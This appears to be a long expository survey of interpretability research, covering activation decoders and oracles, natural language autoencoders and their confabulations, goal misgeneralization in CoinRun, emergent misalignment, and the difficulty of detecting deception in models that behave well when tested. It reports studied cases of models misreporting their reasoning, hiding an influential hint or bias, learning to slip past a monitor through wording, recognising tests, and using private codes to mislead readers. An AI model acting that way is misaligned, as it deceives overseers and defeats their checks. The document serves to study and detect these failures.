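Their system uses an encoder to read Llama's activations and select 16 concepts from a list of 32,768 for each piece of text. A decoder, an adapted copy of Llama, receives only the selected concepts. The researchers first trained the system on passages of web text split into three consecutive parts. Llama read the first two, the encoder read Llama's activations from the second, and the decoder had to predict the third. They then trained the decoder to answer questions in English, such as whether Llama was assuming that a user was married. The encoder never receives the question,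 so it has to select concepts useful for many questions. A person can inspect the concepts behind any answer.

In one test, Llama received a homework question about a large prime number, along with a "top-secret shortcut" that contained the answer. When the researchers asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever mathematical trick. The decoder revealed the hint much more often than Llama did. The decoder did best when the researchers gave it the full activations instead of limiting it to 16 concepts, but then there was no list of concepts for a person to inspect.

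In another test, the researchers asked why Llama refuses harmful requests. Llama usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. The researchers treat this as independent support for the decoder's answer, but the support is weak. The requests were for things like bombs and bank robberies, so a legal concept could be active because the request describes a crime, even if it has nothing to do with the refusal.

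The researchers had better evidence about why Llama ranks 9.11 above 9.9. In about 30% of cases, the decoder's explanation was that Llama was considering times and dates, and in over 90%, concepts related to dates were among the most active. An intervention in earlier research supports this explanation, because suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the error.

### Steinhardt's argument

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers on that project, made a general case for this kind of training in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), partly in reply to Neel Nanda's pragmatic programme and Leo Gao's ambitious one. He proposes that researchers:

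1. choose a task that an AI assistant can do well only if it has learned something important about a network's internal structure
2. train the assistant on that task with a large amount of data
3. make what it has learned available to people, for example by forcing it through a short list of concepts

Steinhardt expects training to push the assistant towards a complete understanding of the network, which is Gao's aim. People would get answers they can often test, as Nanda wants. More data and computing power should improve the assistant without more human effort. The paper on concept decoders links prediction to understanding more strongly, arguing that an assistant's "competence implies understanding".

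How well this inference works depends on the task. An assistant that can reliably pick out which neurons to disable to stop a behaviour must have learned something about what causes that behaviour. But Transluce's decoder learned mainly by predicting how web pages continued. It was rewarded for predicting the real continuation, not what Llama would have written, so it could do well by working out the topic and then guessing as any good language model would. Training it to match Llama's own predictions gave slightly worse results. Some measures of the concepts' interpretability levelled off at around 100 million tokens (pieces of text), so complete understanding has not yet been achieved.

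Even an assistant that fully understood a network might not pass that understanding on. The list of concepts is meant to convey it, but the descriptions can be hard to use. In one example, the decoder had to say which gender Llama was assuming for a user, and the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations without an intermediate list of concepts. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples. The examples were questions about hidden instructions that the target model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations.

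The team then tested the oracles on information not in the target's prompt. They took models that other researchers had trained to help a player guess a secret word without saying it. An oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other method that looked inside the model. The team also trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, up from about 5% without training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. Oracles can therefore recover some knowledge stored in a model's weights, though not reliably.

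On many other tasks, an oracle could do well by reconstructing the text the target had read and answering from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, for some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what the describing model could learn from the text. Success on those tasks doesn't show that an oracle has learned anything about the target's processing.

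Karvonen and colleagues also warn that oracles often make wrong guesses and rarely express uncertainty. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight responses agreed. In the secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but produced an answer in only 19.4% of cases. The method also can't catch mistakes that the oracle makes consistently.

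A question can also suggest its own answer. If researchers ask whether a model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle may say yes because that sounds plausible.

### Turning activations into text and back

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of models that translate an activation into English and back again. Each round of training has five steps:

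1. Run the target model on some text and record its activations at one layer and one position in the text. Together these numbers form a vector, h.
2. Give h to the verbaliser, a copy of the target model, in the place where a word would normally go. The verbaliser writes four or five short snippets describing it.
3. Give only those snippets to the reconstructor, a second copy that stops at the layer h came from. The reconstructor produces its own estimate of h.
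4. Measure the squared distance between h and the estimate.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce this error, and reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small errors.

The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the estimates ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the estimates give 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0.

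Untrained copies of the target model write nonsense when they receive an activation in place of a word. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They used these guesses for the initial training of both copies. This brought the variance explained to about 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

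A low reconstruction error does not require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments without the initial training, some verbalisers began to write garbled text even as their scores rose. The finished verbalisers write readable English because they were first trained on Claude's summaries and the team penalised them for straying far from that style.

### Evidence that the texts describe something real

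One test used a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the verbaliser's text for Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested the model had already chosen its rhyme. The researchers edited the text to replace "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

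The edit might have made the word "mouse" more likely without changing a plan. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, but a user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the verbaliser's text so that even numbers were penalised and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit named no particular number, so it must have affected something earlier in the process. Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the activation to the choice, but argue that it doesn't show the activation is a belief about rewards rather than a representation of the instructions. The behaviour was also fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public version of the model.

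Researchers have also found other evidence for explanations that the texts suggested. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The verbaliser's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. Researchers found support for this using a tracing method like the one Lindsey and colleagues used on Haiku's addition. Anthropic has also used the texts to look for hidden aims and evaluation awareness.

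### Invented details

The verbaliser often gets the theme right and the details wrong. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. In the poem example, it quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket" that wasn't in the prompt. Researchers call these inventions confabulations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a less technical account of the method, says that the company's researchers read the texts for themes and try to confirm findings independently before fully trusting them.

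Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested three ways to tell which claims are true. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. Claims that recurred in the texts for several nearby positions were more likely to be true than those that appeared only once. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether any one claim was true. All three tests used claims about the passage the model had read, which a checker can compare with the passage, and didn't cover claims about the model's reasoning, which people most want to check.

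The team found that the rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat with further training, though it should have fallen if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' texts contradicted the source passage or had no support in it. Unsupported claims can still be true, so these figures are not error rates.

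Yet the verbaliser's texts were useful for prediction. Given only one of these texts, another language model could pick the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. One passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the verbaliser's text gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". Someone reading that text would learn that the passage was about a person's real name, which helps in guessing what comes next, but would get the name wrong.

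Lek and colleagues think the scoring is partly to blame, because it depends on a single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a text correctly rules out up and down. The remaining two directions cancel out, so the reconstructor's best guess is no better than before and the text gets no extra reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation and has it use the text to remove the blur. Ruling out two directions then helps the reconstructor. Compared with standard training, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims by 8 to 17 percentage points with little loss of usefulness, but the share was still at least 60% for every model.

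### A good score does not show which claims are true

Šekrst and Geld explain why a false explanation can go undetected even when the reconstruction is very good. They imagine a text which says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. If so, deleting the second part would not change the score. Replacing it with a false account, such as that the model is guessing the reader's social class, would change the score only if the new words changed the reconstructor's estimate.

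Experiments on open models suggest that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when its explanations contain implausible or false claims. In Zhang and Turner's *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder whose initial training used entirely implausible guesses about what a model was thinking reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal ones, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took texts from one of Anthropic's released autoencoders and changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative. Reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. The true proportion is probably higher, because the method also missed many things that the activations were known to contain. But reconstruction remained good when the texts were paraphrased and became much worse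 when Dingeto hid the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of the text.

Dingeto also found that simple classifiers had much more trouble recovering specific facts than the gist from the activations. The verbaliser may therefore be filling in details that the activation doesn't contain, in the fluent style it learned at the start.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that readers learn the truth. Suppose a verbaliser swapped the words "rabbit" and "mouse" throughout its text, and the reconstructor swapped them back. Every score would stay the same, but readers would be misled. Such private codes don't seem to be the main problem in practice. When Anthropic's team paraphrased its verbaliser's texts and translated them into French, the scores fell only slightly. However, Dingeto found private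 codes in small artificial experiments, and Denamganaï found some sign of them in one of two released autoencoders.

Denamganaï then measured what readers can learn from the verbaliser's text. A language model read the text and had to choose between a true account of a conversation and similar accounts with one or two false claims. A score of 0% matched a reader given text from the wrong conversation, and 100% meant every choice was correct. The reader scored only 12% for one target model and about 25% for the other, but at least 92% when given the conversation's transcript. Readers were much better at telling which conversation a text came from, so the texts identify an activation fairly well but rarely help a reader reject a false account that is close to the truth.

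In a further test, which concerned the model's own processing, Denamganaï put a hint in a multiple-choice question and ran the model again without it to find out whether the hint had caused the answer. A simple classifier could detect from the activations whether it had, but the verbaliser's texts never mentioned the hint. Transluce's decoder did reveal a hint, but only after the researchers asked it about shortcuts. Asking the explaining model a specific question can suggest an answer, but without one its text may omit what the investigator needs to know.

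These critics mostly tested open models much smaller than Claude Opus 4.6, so their figures may not apply to it. The logical objection still applies, because the reconstruction error is the same for a model of any size.

Šekrst and Geld suggest testing claims about what an activation does the way Anthropic's team tested the rabbit. A researcher edits the claim and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the result doesn't change, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does change, the researcher adds the difference to the target's activations and checks whether the model behaves as the claim implies. This takes longer than reading the explanation, but it can detect false claims.

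Steinhardt's proposal could build such tests into training, since he suggests predicting the results of interventions as one of the tasks. Karvonen and colleagues mention that other researchers have already trained models to explain the effects of activation patching. This kind of training would reward an explainer for being right about causes, but only for the kinds of intervention researchers had included.

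## Detecting a goal that matched the intended one only in training

A trained explainer can be wrong about interventions it wasn't trained on. Similarly, a target model may learn a goal that fits every situation in training, then competently pursue that goal in new situations where it produces results nobody intended. Researchers call this misgeneralization.

### The agent that ran past the coin

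The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, a network that chooses the character's moves, to play the game. They used reinforcement learning, which automatically makes moves that lead to reward more likely. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

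The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent received a reward only for getting the coin, so the reward was correct. This makes the failure a case of misgeneralization, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes from misspecification, in which developers give a system an imperfect version of the goal they intend. Langosco and colleagues also distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. By their definition, an agent misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new setting and its moves are more probable if it is pursuing a goal than if it is not. They tested this definition in a small grid world, where they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old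 position was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and got lost. They accept that nobody could do this calculation for a large, complex environment.

Success rates alone can hide the problem. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. This does not show that it was trying to get the coin, because an agent that ignores coins will still bump into many of them on its way to the right. A baseline agent collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the paper suggests that the standard agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

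### Why more training levels do not help

Suppose that one observer thinks the agent is after the coin and another thinks it just goes right. On every training level, they predict the same moves. We can write the effect of the evidence as a rule for updating odds:

new odds = old odds × P(moves | it seeks the coin) ÷ P(moves | it goes right)

If both explanations give the moves the same probability, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who starts out thinking the coin is four times as likely to be the goal will still think so after watching 100,000 levels.

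Testing the agent on a level with the coin somewhere else can quickly change the odds that it is seeking the coin. Suppose a coin-seeking agent would miss such a coin once in 50 levels, and one that goes right would miss it half the time. A miss is then 25 times as likely from the agent that goes right, so a single miss changes the odds from 4 to 1 in favour of coin-seeking to about 6 to 1 against. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels like this "distinguishing".

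Whether a level can distinguish between explanations depends on which ones are being compared. An agent that heads for the wall at the end of the level would run past a moved coin, and so would an agent that goes right. To separate these two explanations, Langosco's team built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

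Once researchers know which difference matters, a small change to training can fix the problem. Randomly placing the coin in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. Sometimes more variation is needed. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco's agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

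### What each criterion would need

By the predictive criterion, both observers understand the agent perfectly until someone tests them on a level where the coin is somewhere other than the right-hand end. Testing them on new levels of the usual kind wouldn't distinguish them, because the coin is always at the right-hand end there too.

A causal test would change the agent's internal representation of the coin. If copying in activations from a level with the coin on the left made the character turn left, that would be evidence that the coin's position affects the agent's choice. But researchers would have to find that representation first. In training levels the coin is always at the level's end, so a classifier trained to detect the coin's position from the activations would do equally well by detecting the end of the level instead. Researchers need images in which the coin has moved or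 disappeared to separate the two, and if they can make those, they could also let the agent play the altered levels and see where it goes.

Looking inside a model can still suggest which images to make. Langosco's agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimates were high at the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible there. The researchers calculated how much each part of the picture affected those estimates, and the end wall scored at least as high as the coin. This was a good clue that something was wrong, but it was misleading as a description of the actor, which ran straight through the wall.

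On the unificationist account, "goes right" is the better explanation once we have seen both kinds of level, because it covers them with one principle. An observer who had seen only training levels might also have preferred it because it is simpler, and would have been right. Preferring the simpler explanation wouldn't help in another of the team's mazes, where the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, but "seeks yellow things" is no simpler than "seeks lines". Training also hadn't settled which of these the developers wanted.

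### Whether internals predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

If nobody has thought of the distinguishing test, forecasting the model's behaviour from its internals would help. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from 2022, argues that this is mostly hopeless for very capable systems. Such a system may be computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to find out what it will do is to run it. A commenter replied that rough predictions may be enough. We can't forecast the moves of AlphaZero, a chess-playing program, without running it, but knowing roughly how it works would let us predict that it will win. Similarly, someone worried about the CoinRun agent's goal only needs to predict where the agent is heading, not each jump.

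Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this on 270 small models that judged strings of brackets. A model could get every training string right by checking that the string had as many closing brackets as opening ones, or by checking that the brackets were also properly nested. The string ")(" passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule, and the researchers kept all such strings out of training. All the models were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training. On the excluded kind, most models clustered around one rule or the other.

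The researchers then examined the models' attention heads on familiar strings. Some heads tracked where closing brackets outnumbered the opening ones so far. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. So the activations on familiar strings contained evidence, missing from the outputs, of which rule a model would follow on new ones.

But most of these heads did not produce the rule they predicted. When the researchers removed the pattern by making all the heads attend evenly, models with the most common type of head followed the nesting rule more closely, so those heads had been working against the rule they predicted. Li and colleagues conclude that a pattern can predict behaviour well without accurately describing the mechanism. Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it could change behaviour on new strings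 substantially. An ablation that has little effect in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence that a part won't matter elsewhere.

The forecasts required many similar models and knowledge of how they behaved on strings where the two rules give different answers. A developer with one large model and no such strings could not learn which head goes with which rule. The study also casts doubt on using simplicity to predict which rule a model will learn. Penalising large weights in training pushed two-layer models towards nesting but one-layer and three-layer models towards counting, although people often expect it to favour simple solutions.

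In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues got better forecasts by using parts of the model that do cause its output. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and tried to predict whether its answers would be right. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price fell between two limits. Earlier research had located the activations that hold the task's intermediate results. The team copied those activations from each new prompt into runs on prompts that the model was known to answer correctly. If the answers changed as the copied results implied, the model was probably using its usual mechanism on the new prompt, so the team predicted that it would answer that prompt correctly.

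They compared this method, counterfactual simulation, with two that ignore causes. One used the model's confidence in its answer, and the other used a classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Familiar price questions | Dollar sign replaced by a lira sign |
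|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Classifier on the last activations | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The classifier was the best of the three until the currency changed, when it did no better than the model's confidence. Across five tasks with two kinds of unfamiliar prompt each, counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten cases and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Counterfactual simulation has less information to use when researchers know little about the mechanism. On familiar questions from a broad multiple-choice exam, where researchers know only a rough outline of the mechanism, the model's confidence did slightly better (0.810 against 0.785).

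This is good evidence that causes predict more reliably than correlations, but the failure in CoinRun is of a different kind. Counterfactual simulation checks whether the mechanism that produced correct answers is still running. When the coin moves, the mechanism that took the agent to the right still works, so this check would probably predict success. It can detect that a model's competence is breaking down, but a competent model with the wrong goal could pass.

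Google DeepMind's experiment with sparse autoencoders, which helped turn Nanda's team towards pragmatic work, had the opposite result. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, whether a user wanted help with something harmful. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, which included tricks absent from training for making harmful requests look innocent and innocent ones look harmful. They expected a classifier that used only a few readable features to ignore accidental patterns and so do better on the new examples. Instead, an ordinary linear classifier using all the activations scored 0.999 on them, while classifiers using about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar examples but distinctly worse on new ones.

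In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) got more mixed results when they looked for features that respond to whether a question is answerable. On new kinds of question, some features did little better than chance, while others beat the ordinary classifiers.

These results don't contradict Huang and colleagues' findings. Huang's team chose activations because interventions had shown what they did, whereas Smith's team chose features because they correlated with the correct labels. Smith's classifiers also predicted the user's intentions rather than Gemma's behavior. One commenter suggested that predicting whether Gemma would refuse would have been a fairer test of whether the features captured Gemma's own concepts. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect set of features might not have helped, because the experiment only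 tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on few concepts. He thinks a fair test would let people read the features and discard those that look irrelevant.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

The readable features did help Smith's team find a flaw in its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The team then noticed that the harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. Like the coin's position, this difference was a spurious cue, one that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. The team removed the difference before comparing its classifiers, which probably helped the ordinary ones, since they might otherwise have relied on it. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, simpler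 methods find such cues about as well.

People without that expertise may not notice a cue even when an explanation contains it. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues such as a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images for one category. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to that category more than 85% of the time. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some participants that there might be a spurious cue. The table gives the median ratings for flawed models.

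| What participants saw | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers only | 4 | 4 |
| Answers, with influential pixels highlighted | 3 | 3 |
| Answers, with scores for the influence of named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Answers, with the most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people less enthusiastic about the flawed models but did not lead them to reject them. People who saw influential training images were equally lukewarm about models without the flaw. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the flawed models, and a concept gets a score only if someone has already thought of testing it. Highlighting could also make people suspect models that did not rely on the tag, because it often picked out the tag in those models too. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this and argues that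 some explanations of this kind may be effective for detecting unknown cues.

In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), people saw which words had led a model to judge a review fake. When they couldn't work out why a word mattered, they ignored it or made up an explanation with no basis in the model's behaviour. They reasoned better about the model when they also had descriptions of the broader language patterns behind the words.

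Newer methods use a language model to suggest possible biases. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) had one read about 30 job, loan or university applications and suggest what might sway a decision. The system then produced pairs of applications that differed only in that detail and tested seven models on them. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified the applicant with a minority religion. When this changed its decision, its written reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time, and otherwise interpreted the same debts and income differently. Without examining any activations, the researchers also found preferences that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as one for applicants who spoke Spanish.

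*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applies a similar approach to models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The word "never" is associated with contradictions in the training data, but a model may not rely on that cue. To test this, the system rewrites sentences to remove a suspected cue while keeping the meaning, and checks whether the model's answer shifts. Of ten cues in the data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a related model, on six.

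Neither method would easily have caught the CoinRun agent. Ravuru and Srivastava screen suspected cues by looking at training examples where the cue points to the wrong answer, and CoinRun's training levels include none. Arcuschin's team makes its own such examples, but the language model bases its suggestions on the inputs. If the coin is in the same place in all of them, the model is unlikely to suggest moving it.

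A model's internals might reveal a shortcut that researchers didn't know to test for. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for shortcuts in image classifiers by breaking their activations into concepts, without using labels for the shortcuts. Suppressing the suspect concepts substantially improved accuracy on the worst-affected groups of images in two standard tests.

Marks thinks discovering unsuspected problems accounts for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. He sees more value in cases where people know what the unwanted cue is but can't collect data that separates it from the intended one. In earlier research, he and his colleagues removed gender from a model that guessed people's occupations from their biographies. They read the model's features and deleted those related to gender, without any examples that separated gender from occupation. He concedes that deleting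 gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it looked. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into creating the data as they would into interpretability. That is clearly right for CoinRun, since moving a coin is easy. It is less clear for a model that might be telling people what they believe instead of what is true, because separating the two requires examples where people are wrong and the developers know it.

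### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Language models can misgeneralize too. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, points out that training on human feedback may reward an agent for looking correct instead of finishing the task, and that a small mismatch between the two can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. Developers can have another model check each step of the agent's reasoning, but the evidence that this works comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that it would reveal an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

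Researchers have studied a related effect, emergent misalignment, much more closely. They train a finished model further on harmful examples from one narrow area, such as bad medical or risky financial advice, and it begins to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Unlike in CoinRun, the training itself rewards bad behaviour. But the ambiguity is the same, since "give bad medical advice" and "be harmful" both fit every example.

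Nobody can yet reliably predict which models this will happen to. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were generally affected more severely (a correlation of 0.67). Good behaviour before the narrow training doesn't help much in predicting this. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models that had misbehaved substantially less beforehand were still susceptible and ended up giving comparably extreme answers.

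Developers can at least watch for the change during training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models learned the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping early usually avoided the problem while keeping more than 90% of the performance on the task. Knowing when to stop requires testing the model on unrelated questions during training, which a developer would do only if they already suspected that the training might affect behavior beyond the task.

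Evidence from inside the models is mixed. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models trained separately on different narrow topics. Three of the five attention heads most strongly associated with misalignment were in the same places in every model, and activations from those heads in one model could partly replace those in another. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on superficial features of the training text, and found little evidence of a stable internal signature. The models' activations drifted back and forth during training whether the models were becoming more or less aligned.

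The two papers may both be right, because finding what misaligned models have in common is easier than forecasting which model will become misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) attempts the forecast directly. It fits a simple statistical model that uses activations recorded before the narrow training to predict how harmless the answers to particular questions will be afterwards. Like Li's forecasts about brackets, this method needs models whose later behaviour researchers have already measured.

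## Detecting deception in a model that behaves well when tested

Moving the coin reveals the CoinRun agent's goal because the agent can't detect that it is being tested. A language model can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use. If a model with a harmful aim behaves well whenever it suspects a test, its results will match those of an honest model. A clean result that is equally likely from either model doesn't change the odds that the model is honest, however often testers repeat the test.

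Deception is the hardest case for the predictive criterion because someone who believes the model is honest will predict every test result correctly. Their predictions will fail only after testing ends.

### Rare behaviour and recognised tests

Testers can miss a harmful behaviour just because it is rare. Suppose that a model does something harmful on one input in a million, and that testers run it on 10,000 inputs drawn at random from ordinary use. The chance that they see the behaviour at least once is

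1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. For a 95% chance, they would need about three million inputs. Someone who predicts that the model always behaves well will be right 99.9999% of the time, but if people send it a billion requests, it will do the harmful thing about 1,000 times.

If the behaviour is rare, developers could run more tests or, if the method ever works for large models, deduce a mechanistic estimate of how often it occurs. A model that recognises tests is a bigger problem. If this model recognised 99% of tests and behaved well in them, testers would need about 300 million inputs for the same 95% chance, and no number would be enough if it recognised every test.

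### What counts as deception

A model can say false things for many reasons, only some of them deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. This is close to the standard view in philosophy, which Williams and colleagues summarise as intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief. Lying, by contrast, requires stating something one doesn't believe. A footballer who feints deceives an opponent without saying anything, and a novelist writes falsehoods without lying to anyone. On these definitions, deception requires intentions and lying requires beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have either.

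Smith and his co-authors borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with the shape of its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player's bluff is more sophisticated, because she acts on what she expects her opponent to believe. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play is harder to place, because it may be trying to fool its owner or it may have learned that whining opens doors. One way to find out is to see what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it carries on exactly as before, it is probably acting out of habit.

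The same ambiguity affects AI models. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have been planning to get round the monitor, or just have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they say further experiments would be needed to tell.

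Role-play causes another problem. In one scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents. There has been an incident at the facility, and the President asks whether the documents are still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him they were, and described its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze. MASK counts this answer as dishonest, but Gemini seems to have been writing fiction. When researchers asked it who would be most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often answered that an AI safety researcher or engineer would.

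A prompt can also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince it otherwise. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Gemini's claim to be Qwen was false, but if Gemini believed it, the claim was not a lie. A detector that did not flag the claim would then be right, but a benchmark that compared the claim with the facts would count this as an error.

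### From aims and beliefs to activations

Deception is defined in terms of beliefs and aims, but interpretability researchers describe models in terms of activations and the algorithms that produce them. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that researchers have to work out how these two kinds of description are related before they can build a reliable detector. Learning more about mechanisms will not be enough if they don't know which ones amount to deception.

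A state of mind would be easiest to detect if it corresponded to a single quantity inside the model. Refusal seems to work roughly like this. Some models have a direction in their activations that reliably triggers a refusal, so a researcher can read off whether the model is set to refuse. Deception might instead be spread over several overlapping mechanisms, or it might not correspond to any particular part. The essay compares this last possibility to a chess program that searches through possible moves. The program's knowledge that one move is better than another lies in the whole search. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and playing fields and then asks where the University is. Someone who looks for the part of a network that deceives may be making the same mistake.

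The essay proposes breaking strategic deception down into capacities to study separately, such as modelling the user's beliefs, knowing whether training has ended, and pursuing an aim over a long time. Models use these capacities often, so researchers can collect examples without waiting for a model to scheme. The drawback is that honest work requires many of the same capacities. A good teacher, for instance, has to model what a pupil believes.

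People often predict what a thing will do by assuming that it has certain beliefs and aims and will act sensibly on them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. For example, someone playing against a chess computer can expect it to protect its queen without knowing anything about its code. Dennett argued that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour over a wide range of situations, the system really does have those beliefs and aims, whatever is happening inside it. If he is right, the search for their inner counterparts is less pressing.

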